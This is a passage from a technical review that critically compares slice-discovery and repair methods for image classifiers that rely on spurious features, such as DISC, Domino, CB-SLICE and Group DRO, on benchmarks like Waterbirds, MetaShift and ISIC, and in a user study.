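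The score is the share of the ten top-ranked regions that show the planted feature. Varma and colleagues adapted GEORGE, Domino and failure directions to work on regions, and gave every method the same regions. For the photographs, these were the dataset's annotated object boxes. The comparison also included a random ranking and an earlier method by Yang and colleagues that compares accuracy on images with and without each feature. In the last column, both accuracy gaps had to exceed 40 points.

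| Method | All 654 settings | The 168 strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 21.2% | 12.5% |
| Failure directions | 20.1% | 1.5% |
| GEORGE | 19.3% | 7.7% |
| Domino | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 20.0% | 42.0% |
| RaVL | 61.8% | 91.1% |

RaVL's lead is large, but the comparison is weak evidence of how well the other methods do the task they were designed for. Varma and colleagues report a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, but that baseline is the random ranking, since no other method did better than that across all the settings. They conclude that methods designed for whole images don't adapt easily to regions.

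The scores below chance suggest why. If a model relies heavily on flowers to recognise butterflies, it will miss the butterflies without flowers. A method that looks for failing examples will then tend to choose regions from pictures with few or no flowers, and the more the model relies on flowers, the fewer those pictures will contain. Failure directions fell to 1.5% in the strongest settings, which is far too low to be an accident. The pictures without flowers might still be the slice that a developer looking at whole images needs to see.

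The artificial images also raise RaVL's average. On the 171 settings that used photographs and the smaller of the two CLIP models, it scored 46.0%.

### CB-SLICE's comparison

Konforti and colleagues (2026) compared CB-SLICE with five other methods on four datasets. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary network and two concept bottleneck models, one sequential and one joint. They trained the sequential model's concept encoder before its label predictor, and trained the joint model's encoder and predictor together. CB-SLICE can't run on the ordinary network. Each cell below gives precision-at-10, then purity.

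| Dataset and model | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.25 | – |
| Waterbirds, sequential | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| Waterbirds, joint | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
| MetaShift, ordinary | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.40 / 0.34 | – |
| MetaShift, sequential | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
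| MetaShift, joint | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |

In this MetaShift task, which differs from the one with beds and benches, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, and the training data includes 150 exceptions of each kind. GEORGE matches CB-SLICE on the sequential model. Some of CB-SLICE's leads elsewhere are small compared with the variation between the five runs. On the sequential Waterbirds model, for example, CB-SLICE scored 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and Domino scored 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Spotlight and k-means did badly throughout.

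Domino's 0.53 on Waterbirds and its perfect score in the FACTS comparison come from different tests. Yenamandra and colleagues scored the methods on the usual test set, where landbirds on water make up 39% of the images and waterbirds on land 11%. Konforti and colleagues rebuilt the validation set to resemble the training data, which reduced these shares to 4.2% and 1.2%. The rebuilt set contains only 44 waterbirds on land, and the ordinary network misclassifies about 11 of them. This test is harder, and it is more realistic because a developer who doesn't know about a slice can't collect extra examples of it.

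The small number of slices may also have hurt Domino's performance. Konforti and colleagues chose the number with the Silhouette score, which gave Domino four slices on Waterbirds, compared with ten for CB-SLICE. Domino's original experiments used 25 clusters. Domino starts by assigning its slices to the cells of the confusion matrix, and with two classes there are four cells, so in this test it began as little more than the simple baseline.

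The per-group accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report give a rough estimate of that baseline's score. Of the 42 landbirds that the ordinary network classifies as waterbirds, about 26 are on water, and of the 41 waterbirds it classifies as landbirds, about 11 are on land. Ten images chosen at random from each set would score about 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.59 for the sequential bottleneck model and 0.53 for the joint one. CB-SLICE clearly improves on these estimates, and Domino improves on them by less.

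The purity scores call for the same caution, because CB-SLICE clusters only the images that the model gets wrong, while Domino's slices can include correctly classified ones. Discarding the correctly classified images would alone give a purity of 0.59 and 0.53 on the two bottleneck models, far above Domino's 0.17 and 0.24. Most of the difference in purity could therefore come from this one decision. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can also favour many small slices over a few large ones.

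CB-SLICE also had the advantage that the planted feature was among its labelled concepts. The Waterbirds test shows that it can pick out the right concepts from a list of 116, but doesn't show how it would perform if the background were missing from the list. HiBug2 also received the true concept labels, instead of its usual GPT tags, but scored no more than 0.25 on Waterbirds. The researchers had it search all the images together instead of class by class, because the slices within classes were too small to score. A slice such as "lake" then consists mostly of waterbirds, which the model usually classifies correctly.

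The results on the other two datasets are harder to interpret. On the task of adding two handwritten digits, CB-SLICE scored 0.95 and 1.0, while Domino scored 0.44 and 0.41. But both bottleneck models got every example in the two planted groups wrong, which makes the groups unusually easy to find among the errors. For CelebA, where the task is to tell men from women, the paper lists women with heavy makeup as one of the planted failures. Its accuracy table divides women by lipstick instead, and the models do worse on women without it (68.4% against 98.3% for the sequential model), so it is unclear which women the CelebA scores refer to.

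CB-SLICE's precision on Waterbirds stayed at about 0.8 when DenseNet-121 replaced ResNet-18 as the encoder, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on one network design.

### Limits of planted slices

None of these comparisons evaluates DISC, although Varma and colleagues and Konforti and colleagues both cite it. Precision-at-10 doesn't apply directly because DISC ranks concepts instead of failing images. The test of Domino's descriptions would suit both methods better. Researchers could plant a link between cats and beds, then check how high "bed" ranks among DISC's concepts and Domino's phrases. They would have to vary how evenly the beds are spread across the training data, since DISC depends on that and Domino doesn't.

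Yu and colleagues also object that planted slices come from existing labels, so a method gets no credit for finding a real failure that the labels don't describe. For example, CB-SLICE found a slice of handwritten 3s that the model misclassifies as 2s. This slice matches neither planted group, and Konforti and colleagues could judge such slices only by looking at them. Simulated models avoid this problem because they have no coherent failures other than the planted ones, but their errors aren't caused by anything in the images. They also have no embeddings of their own, so they can't be used to test methods that rely on the classifier's embeddings.

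Choosing the best match requires a record of the true slice. A developer wouldn't have one, and with 25 slices would have to decide which to look at first. On NICO++95, Yenamandra and colleagues sorted the slices by the model's accuracy and checked whether those made up mainly of exceptions came first. The average precision of this ordering was 0.97 for FACTS and 0.92 for Domino, so low accuracy was a good guide to these slices on this dataset.

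A method can also get ten images right while missing most of the slice. Yenamandra and colleagues therefore took as many top-ranked images from each matched slice as the true slice had members, and counted how many of the members were among them. On NICO++95, FACTS found 34% of the members and Domino found 15%. But on Waterbirds, the precision of FACTS stayed fairly stable even over the first 642 images, the size of the smaller planted group. CB-SLICE can recover a whole planted group only if the model misclassifies every image in it. For the joint Waterbirds model, its slices can contain at most 19% of the landbirds on water, because the model labels the other 81% correctly.

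## Repairing the model as a test of what was discovered

Tests with planted slices need a record of the right answer. Repairing the model is another way to check a discovery. If a network fails on images of cats without beds because it relies on beds to recognize cats, weakening that reliance should raise its accuracy on those images. If a method has identified the wrong feature, correcting for that feature should help much less.

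A repair may help for reasons unrelated to the discovery, since many changes to training make a network more robust. It can also fail even when the discovery was right. DISC helps separate these possibilities because Wu and colleagues also tested versions of it with parts removed or replaced.

### Repair with known groups

Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, shows what a repair can achieve when someone has labelled the groups. Training only on the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the usual algorithm trains on all the groups and raises the weights of those with high losses. Delzer and Bender describe a further adjustment, which adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 1, that adds 0.134 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, which shifts weight towards the smaller group.

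Even when the groups are known, Group DRO, a standard repair method, has nothing left to correct once a network has memorised the minority examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with two forms of regularisation, strong weight decay and early stopping, which keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

### DISC's results

Wu and colleagues compared DISC with twelve other training methods on four datasets, repeating every experiment three times. The table shows some of the results, with worst-group accuracy in the first three columns and the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), as a percentage, in the last.

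| Method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1 ± 4.8 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 36.4 ± 0.7 |
| ERM with ordinary data augmentation | 65.7 ± 3.3 | 76.4 ± 2.0 | 35.7 ± 0.3 | 38.9 ± 1.5 |
| Upweighting minority groups | 60.5 ± 3.8 | 76.2 ± 1.4 | 30.7 ± 1.5 | 39.2 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 30.0 ± 1.4 | 45.5 ± 3.6 |
| JTT | 64.6 ± 2.3 | 86.7 ± 1.5 | 33.4 ± 0.9 | 33.8 ± 0.0 |
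| Group DRO | 66.0 ± 3.8 | 90.6 ± 1.1 | 30.8 ± 0.8 | 36.4 ± 0.9 |
| DISC | 73.5 ± 1.4 | 88.7 ± 0.4 | 36.1 ± 1.8 | 55.1 ± 2.3 |

On MetaShift's cats and dogs, DISC beat ERM by 11.4 points and Group DRO, the best of the other methods, by 7.5. Group DRO's modest result makes sense because no training photograph is an exception to the furniture rule, so reweighting the photographs cannot expose it. DISC creates exceptions by blending beds into photographs of dogs.

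The test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, so the 7.5 points amount to about 15 cats or 19 dogs. Because every test animal appears with shelves, worst-group accuracy in this task is the accuracy on whichever animal the network recognises less well. DISC's average accuracy was 75.5%, the same as that of ERM with ordinary augmentation, so DISC made no fewer mistakes than that baseline but spread them more evenly between cats and dogs.

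Moving the threshold at which the network answers "cat" could have a similar effect without changing what the network has learned. The gain is still informative, because a network that treats indoor settings as evidence for "cat" would probably make lopsided errors. But the score alone can't show whether DISC removed the cause of the imbalance or only offset it.

On Waterbirds, DISC came within two points of Group DRO, which uses group labels. Wu and colleagues suggest that DISC fell short because the images in the concept bank don't exactly match the backgrounds. But DISC also used group labels, to give the minority group extra weight. Upweighting alone raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 76.2%, half of the improvement from ERM to DISC, and there is no published DISC result without upweighting. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on a newer repair method, nevertheless lists DISC's Waterbirds result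 among those obtained without group labels.

FMoW consists of satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, grouped by five regions of the world. The training set has 34,816 images from Europe but only 1,582 from Africa. Nobody has established which features are spurious. DISC's worst-group accuracy is 0.4 points higher than ordinary augmentation's, a difference well within the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues claim that DISC has the best average and worst-group accuracy on FMoW, but in their table ordinary augmentation has the higher average (55.5% against 53.9%).

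### Skin lesions with reversed correlations

ISIC is the hardest of the four tasks. The network has to tell melanomas from benign lesions in skin photographs that may also contain dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink or coloured patches. The dataset has 1,826 training, 154 validation and 618 test images. The training splits strengthen the correlations between these seven features and the diagnosis, and the test splits reverse them.

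Seven features that can each be present or absent form 128 combinations, which leaves fewer than five test images per combination. Worst-group accuracy would therefore be mostly noise, so Wu and colleagues report the average AUROC over the splits instead. Methods that need group labels received them only for hair, one of the seven features, which puts Group DRO at a disadvantage.

ERM's AUROC of 36.4% is well below the 50% that guessing would give, as one would expect if the network relied on features that now predict the wrong label. DISC's 55.1% was the only result above chance among the thirteen methods.

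The network trained with DISC is still a very poor melanoma detector. Of the 18.7 points that DISC gained over ERM, 13.6 only bring the score up to chance. The experiment is good evidence that DISC reduced the network's reliance on the misleading features, but much weaker evidence that the network learned to recognise melanomas.

### Separating discovery from augmentation

DISC blends training images with pictures of other things, which might help whatever the pictures show. Wu and colleagues examined this with three altered versions of DISC:

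- The first ignores concept sensitivity and blends in concepts chosen at random.
- The second keeps the sensitivity scores but replaces blending with reweighting. It gives less weight to images whose embeddings align with the suspicious concepts.
- The third computes the scores once, from the ERM network, and never updates them.

The measures are the same as before, and the ERM row repeats the main results for comparison.

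| Version | MetaShift | Waterbirds | FMoW | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1 | 63.7 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| Random concepts | 64.5 | 85.9 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| Reweighting | 62.5 | 81.4 | 32.0 | 35.9 |
| Fixed scores | 68.3 | 86.5 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Full DISC | 72.6 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 55.1 |

(DISC's MetaShift score is 72.6% here and 73.5% in the main results.)

Blending in random concepts achieves 89% of DISC's gain over ERM on Waterbirds and 69% on ISIC, but only 23% on MetaShift and none on FMoW. The Waterbirds gain therefore depends little on the sensitivity scores and is weak evidence of successful discovery. MetaShift provides the best evidence that choosing the right concepts matters. Random blending left its worst group at 64.5%, which also makes it less likely that DISC merely shifts the balance between cats and dogs.

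These comparisons have no error bars. In the main results, DISC's scores varied by 1.4 points on MetaShift and 2.3 on ISIC, and some other methods' scores varied by more than 5. The 8.1-point gap between random concepts and full DISC on MetaShift is probably real, but the 2.8-point gap on Waterbirds might disappear with more runs.

The hand-picked concept categories may explain why random blending works so well on Waterbirds. Of the 85 concepts in its bank, 27 come from the nature category, so even a random draw often produces a new background. On MetaShift, concepts are drawn from the whole bank, and few of them resemble a bed or a sofa.

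Random blending on ISIC scored 49.3%, almost the same as chance. The reversed test would not lower the score of a network that had stopped using the seven features, but it also would not lower the score of one that had learned nothing. Testing on images in which the features were unrelated to the diagnosis would distinguish between these two cases.

DISC's results on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, are another sign that it has a general regularising effect. Wu and colleagues found that it beat ERM by 13.1% on average over four types of corruption. The corruptions are applied to every class alike, so they aren't spurious features in the sense used here. The improvement suggests that blending makes a network more robust even when there is no shortcut to correct.

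### The right concepts with the wrong repair

The reweighting version uses DISC's own way of finding concepts and does far worse, with 62.5% on MetaShift and 35.9% on ISIC. Judged by repair alone, the discovery step would look useless on both datasets. The formula for the weights suggests why. An image's weight is

exp(−the sum of P_i × max(0, the cosine between its embedding and the CAV of concept i))

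where the probabilities P_i add up to 1. A cosine is never greater than 1, so every weight lies between 0.37 and 1. The largest possible ratio between two weights is 2.7. Waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by 19 to 1, and weights like these can't make up for that. In MetaShift there are no exceptions to favour in the first place.

The version with fixed scores helped on MetaShift but did slightly worse than random concepts on FMoW and ISIC. Wu and colleagues found that it weakened the shortcuts with the highest initial scores, while the network's reliance on others could grow. A repair can also fail, then, because the list of spurious concepts was correct for the network that produced it but went out of date after a few epochs of training.

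### Do the named concepts match the real ones?

Wu and colleagues also checked the names directly. On ISIC, the concepts with the highest sensitivity, summed over training, were "dotted" (0.056), "stripes" (0.032) and "stained" (0.030). For comparison, they measured the known features' association with the diagnosis using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Rulers scored 0.411, ink 0.215 and gel bubbles 0.184.

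The bank contains no "ruler", and "stripes" seems to have stood in for it, since the marks on a ruler look like stripes. "Stained" resembles ink and "dotted" resembles gel bubbles. The matches are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results, and a list of colours and textures offers many chances for a resemblance. The order also differs, since rulers had by far the strongest association but "dotted" scored well above "stripes". A stricter test would have people who haven't been told the known features guess them from DISC's list.

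In another experiment, the researchers removed the true concepts from the bank and ran DISC again.

| Dataset | Removed | Top concepts before | Top concepts after | Drop in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cat) | sofa, bed | wrinkle, bed, curtain | fireplace, bedrooms, paisley | 0.2 points |
| Waterbirds (landbird) | bamboo, forest | bamboo, forests, flowerpot | canopy, ground, plant | 0.9 points |

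Wu and colleagues conclude that DISC is robust to gaps in the bank, because the remaining concepts share properties with the missing one. For example, "forest" and "canopy" both involve leaves and greenness, so their CAVs point in similar directions. This is reassuring if the goal is a better classifier. But MetaShift was an easy case, because its bank still contained the related concepts "bedclothes", "headboard", "pillow" and "armchair".

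The same result is less useful to someone who wants to know the cause of a failure. If the repair works equally well with "bed" or with "fireplace" and "paisley" at the top of the list, its success supports a broader conclusion, perhaps that the network relies on domestic interiors, but it doesn't show that the top name is right.

### Later methods and the effect of tuning

Newer papers still use DISC's 2023 figures as a reference. *SAGE* repeats them exactly, and *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) lists the MetaShift figures and claims to exceed them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports 91.2% on Waterbirds, which is higher than DISC's figure, and 86.7% on MetaShift. Its MetaShift figure may not be comparable with DISC's, because researchers use several versions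 of that task.

Such comparisons also depend heavily on how carefully each team tuned its methods. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, for which they trained more than 5,000 networks. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the three with the highest worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images, and ran each of them three times. Within the recommended ranges, the worst combination's worst-group accuracy was at most 30% of the best combination's.

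With this much tuning, plain ERM scored 80.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues and the 63.7% reported by Wu and colleagues. In its own paper, DISC leads ERM by 25 points. Its lead over the tuned ERM would be 8.6 points, although the experiments also differed in other ways. On UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two spurious features, careful tuning raised the scores of existing methods by an average of 23% over previously published results.

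*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) argues that a dataset is a fair test of repair only if ERM does markedly worse on some groups than on others. By that standard, Waterbirds is a weaker test when ERM is well tuned. The paper also requires a benchmark to separate good methods from bad ones.

### Spurious features that take longer to learn

Joshi and colleagues also tested the assumption, made by methods that infer groups, that a network learns the spurious feature very early. They built a dataset called SpuCoSun from photographs of four kinds of place, such as recreational and residential ones, and used an image generator to add an object to each photograph. The dataset has a fast version and a slow version, and in both, 98.5% of the photographs in each class have that class's usual kind of object. For recreational places, this object is always a golf ball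 in the fast version. In the slow version it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which takes a network longer to learn.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. SPARE clusters a network's outputs early in training, and PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data.

| Method | Groups | Fast feature | Slow feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Not used | 21.9% | 29.3% |
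| JTT | Inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | Known | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| PDE | Known | 66.0% | 67.6% |

With the fast feature, inferring the groups worked about as well as knowing them. With the slow feature, JTT lost 7.7 points and SPARE lost 4.1, while the methods with known groups lost nothing. When a network learns the spurious feature more slowly, its early predictions also reflect the real task, so its early mistakes no longer identify the minority. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the methods assigned more minority images to the majority in this case. EIIL was an exception and did as well as Group DRO on the slow feature. They describe it as far behind PDE there, but the gap is only 1.7 points.

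Datasets with more groups were harder for every method. Averaged over the eight repair methods in the study, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 3.4 points on CelebA and 6.9 on Waterbirds, which have four groups each. It was about 13 points on two datasets with eight groups and 15 on SpuCoSun, which has 16. The problem remained even when the groups were known. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a controlled comparison is impossible because adding groups or classes changes other properties of the data.

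One of their results supports using repair as a test. On three datasets, when the repair method stayed the same, the settings that inferred the groups more accurately also tended to produce higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. They propose choosing settings by the accuracy of the inferred groups, which would avoid retraining a network for each candidate and reduce the computation needed for the search by a factor of about 100. This still requires validation images with group labels.

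This study did not include DISC. DISC uses its ERM network only to cluster the images, so a slow feature might hurt it less than it hurts JTT, but no one seems to have measured this.

### Repair with labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender studied repair with much less data and with group labels that could be wrong. In most tests they used only 800 training images and 200 validation images, with minority groups of 8 and 2 images. They ran each label-based repair once with the true groups and once with groups from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the network's decisions.

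SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. It failed completely when the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, which appears in a face in many different ways. The next table covers the five versions that worked. Both classes have a rare group in the "symmetric" versions, while only one class does in the "asymmetric" versions. The second column shows what share of the images SpRAy placed in each minority group belonged there. The columns after it give worst-group accuracy.

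| Task and spurious feature | SpRAy's minority labels | Before repair | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, SpRAy's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness (symmetric) | 100% and 81.8% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% |
| The same (asymmetric) | 100% | 12.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark (symmetric) | 20.0% and 58.3% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Breast cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast (asymmetric) | 81.8% | 42.1% | 75.6% | 38.6% |
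| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 76.1% and 63.4% | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% |

On the cancer images, the repair improved the model a lot with the true group labels but made it slightly worse with inferred ones. SpRAy's labels for the rare group were fairly good, but only 71.3% and 64.5% of its labels in the healthy class were right. On the smiling task, by contrast, only 6 of the 30 images SpRAy put in one minority group belonged there, yet Group DRO did far better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones.

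Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to the validation set, which they used to decide when to stop training, so the swings are not evidence that bad labels help. A minority group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that classifies 60% of such images correctly will get both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Getting one of these images right or wrong shifts the average over the four groups by 12.5 points, enough to change which network the developer keeps. Before any repair, one network for the cancer task averaged 75.0% over the groups in validation and 55.3% in the test.

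Results with RR-ClArC suggest how large the noise is. This method uses the group labels to compute a CAV for the spurious feature, then penalises the network when moving along that direction changes its output. On the symmetric squares, the average accuracy over the groups was 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true labels, even though SpRAy's labels were wrong for only about 3 of 1,000 images. This 7.2-point difference is about as large as DISC's lead on MetaShift, but DISC's figures are averages of three runs on a larger dataset.

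Across the five tasks and four repair methods that use group labels, average group accuracy rose from 63.7% before repair to 74.3% with the true labels and 71.5% with SpRAy's. Where SpRAy worked, its imperfect labels therefore kept most of the benefit. But getting them took considerable human effort, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. Delzer and Bender instead drew the clusters by hand on plots of the data, already knowing what to look for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results.

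SpRAy sometimes grouped images by features nobody had planted, such as a black bar across some of the tissue images or the background colour of the portraits. These features may have been real shortcuts, but the researchers had no labels for them and couldn't evaluate a repair, so they counted them as failures of SpRAy in this experiment.

The study also includes a repair that worked poorly despite perfect group labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only a network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. On the symmetric squares, DFR with the true group labels raised average group accuracy only from 51.1% to 52.1%, while RR-ClArC reached 79.6% with the same labels. DFR hardly changed the last layer because the network had already memorised all 32 images used for retraining, so its loss on them was close to zero. Delzer and Bender note that new images would probably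 have helped.

### Measuring reliance on the feature

Worst-group accuracy depends on the quality of the discovery, the repair and the tuning. Some researchers instead measure whether the network still responds to the feature they found. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) measures the correlation between an image's loss and its similarity to a discovered concept. On Waterbirds, this correlation was weaker with group DRO, using groups built from the discovered concepts, than with ERM. It was measured after only one epoch of training, so the result doesn't show whether the effect lasted.

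An even more direct test is to add the feature to an image and see whether the prediction changes. *S²COPE* (2026) does this for skin lesions, using 29,967 ISIC images in which coloured patches accompany benign lesions. The method generated descriptions such as "orange circular marker" without being given the artefact's name. The researchers then used these concepts to filter out training images with patches and retrained the classifier. They used patch labels to help choose which concepts to filter on, so the repair was not fully unsupervised.

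Before the repair, pasting a patch into images of melanomas that the classifier had recognised correctly made it miss 74.9% of them, which leaves little doubt that the patches mattered. After the repair, it still missed 59.9%. The filter had found 83.4% of the images with patches, so about one in six remained in the training data, and these may have been enough to preserve much of the shortcut.

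## Tests with users and with data where no slice was planted

A developer who runs Domino on a real model gets groups of pictures. The developer then has to work out what each group has in common and whether the model does worse on that kind of picture in general. Precision-at-10 measures neither step. Studies on data without planted slices can test both, because researchers can collect more examples of a claimed weakness and see whether the model fails on them. These studies can't count the slices a method missed, since nobody knows how many there were.

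### A user study with 15 participants

In 2023, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices help people form correct beliefs about a model. They trained a ResNet-18 network to detect objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, without planting any failures. They then picked five objects at random from those the network found at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from each of three sources:

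- Domino.
- PlaneSpot, which clusters images by the network's own embeddings and confidence, and ranks slices by error rate multiplied by number of errors.
- A baseline that drew photographs at random from those in which the network had missed the object.

This gave 60 slices, 40 of them from the two algorithms. The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or had practical experience in it. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source each came from. Three people saw each slice, so the study collected 180 hypotheses.

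Participants first looked at 40 random photographs of the object to see how well the network usually did. For each slice, they then saw its top 20 photographs, with those the network got wrong outlined in red. They described a group of photographs on which the network underperformed, marked the photographs that matched the description, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

Earlier evaluations often counted a description as a success if it fit most of the pictures. Johnson and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions were true.

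### How the researchers judged a hypothesis

A hypothesis counted as correct if

accuracy on photographs of the object − accuracy on those that match the description > 20 percentage points

The team ranked the photographs by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, because finding every match by hand would have taken too long. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matches, which left 136.

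They also used CLIP to choose the photographs for comparison, taking the 100 closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of broccoli". CLIP seems to rank clear, unobstructed views higher, and these are easier for the network. The matching photographs probably share this bias. The extended version of *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the network's accuracy on these 100 photographs and on all photographs of the object. The last two columns follow from the 20-point rule.

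| Object | Accuracy, 100 closest | Accuracy, all | Hypothesis correct below (100 closest) | Hypothesis correct below (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88% | 76% | 68% | 56% |
| Train | 81% | 73% | 61% | 53% |
| Giraffe | 98% | 83% | 78% | 63% |
| Skis | 62% | 74% | 42% | 54% |
| Broccoli | 88% | 58% | 68% | 38% |

The choice matters most for broccoli. If the network detected broccoli in 65% of the photographs matching a description, the hypothesis would count as correct, even though the network's rate for broccoli in general is lower. When the team compared against all photographs instead, fewer hypotheses counted as correct, but the main findings held. The ranking of the three sources is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

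### How often people were right

| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. Only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than the random ones, but their descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices weren't reliably more accurate.

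The published percentages imply that the team dropped 16 of Domino's 60 hypotheses, 19 of PlaneSpot's and 9 of the baseline's. Even if all of Domino's dropped hypotheses were wrong and all of the baseline's were right, Domino would still lead the baseline by 53% to 45%. But a description with few matching photographs may refer to the kind of rare failure that slice discovery is meant to find, and the study can't show how often people's hypotheses about such failures are right.

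Domino may have had an advantage in the judging, because it groups photographs by their CLIP embeddings and the researchers also used CLIP to find matches. They searched the same test set the algorithms had searched, so unless they removed the slice's own photographs, some of the errors Domino had selected could have counted as evidence for the hypothesis.

### Why coherent slices misled people

The number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06). Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two algorithms' slices.

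Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for errors, so a slice can be a distorted sample of the group it seems to represent. Suppose 300 test photographs show giraffes beside a fence, and the network misses 51 of them, or 17%, the same rate as for giraffes in general. An algorithm could put 20 of these misses in one slice, and a participant who saw them, all outlined in red, would reasonably blame the fences. The participant wouldn't see the 249 photographs in which the network found the giraffe.

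Domino should be prone to this problem, since it tends to separate errors from similar photographs that the network gets right. It still produced the most correct hypotheses, so the problem evidently didn't affect most of its slices.

People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. Two developers looking at the same slice might therefore collect different photographs to repair the network.

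Several participants wanted to see more than 20 photographs, and one wanted to test a description on other images. Johnson and colleagues suggest building tools that look for counterexamples to a user's hypothesis. In the giraffe example, 20 random photographs of giraffes beside fences would include about 17 that the network classified correctly, which should make the user doubt the explanation.

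Understanding the photographs took no special knowledge, and all the participants were students. Radiologists might do better with slices of X-rays, or they might be misled in the same way.

### Checking an explanation on X-rays

Olesen and colleagues used slices to look for the reason chest X-ray classifiers perform differently for men and women. Earlier researchers had found this difference even when the classifiers were trained on equal numbers of each, and a later team had ruled out breast shadows as the cause.

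Their slice discovery method adds a layer to the classifier that compresses its embeddings to 128 numbers, and trains this layer on the classifier's own task so that the compressed embeddings keep what matters for the predictions. It then fits one Gaussian mixture model to the films with the disease and another to those without it, and ranks the resulting slices by their *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the classifier's confidence that the disease is present and the true label (1 for disease, 0 for none). For a diseased film, the squared difference is 0.01 if the classifier is 90% confident of disease, and 0.64 if it is 20% confident.

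For pneumothorax, the slices pointed to chest drains. (In one sentence, the researchers report fewer drains than average in the worst slices of healthy films and more in the worst slices of diseased ones. A drain shortcut would produce the opposite, and so do their Brier scores for films with and without drains, so the sentence is probably a slip.)

When the team equalised drains between the sexes, no significant gap remained. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description, because the team changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on the gap. It doesn't prove that the gap fell to zero, and the test's ten random splits of the data share many of the same patients, so they aren't independent experiments. The slices also differed in which other diseases the patients had, a possible cause that the team didn't test separately.

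They repeated the search for atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. They noticed heart monitor (ECG) cables in the best and worst slices, so they labelled 100 films from each slice to measure how often the cables appeared.

| Films | Cables in the worst slice | Cables in the best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

This is the pattern one would expect if the network used cables as a sign of atelectasis. Labelling films from only these slices also took far less work than labelling the whole collection. But the researchers aren't radiologists, and they didn't repeat the balancing test for cables or report how often men and women had them. Patients on heart monitors may also be sicker or more often lying down, and the network could be responding to that. The cables are worth investigating further, but it is still a guess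 that they explain the gap between men and women for atelectasis.

### Shifted data on which better models do worse

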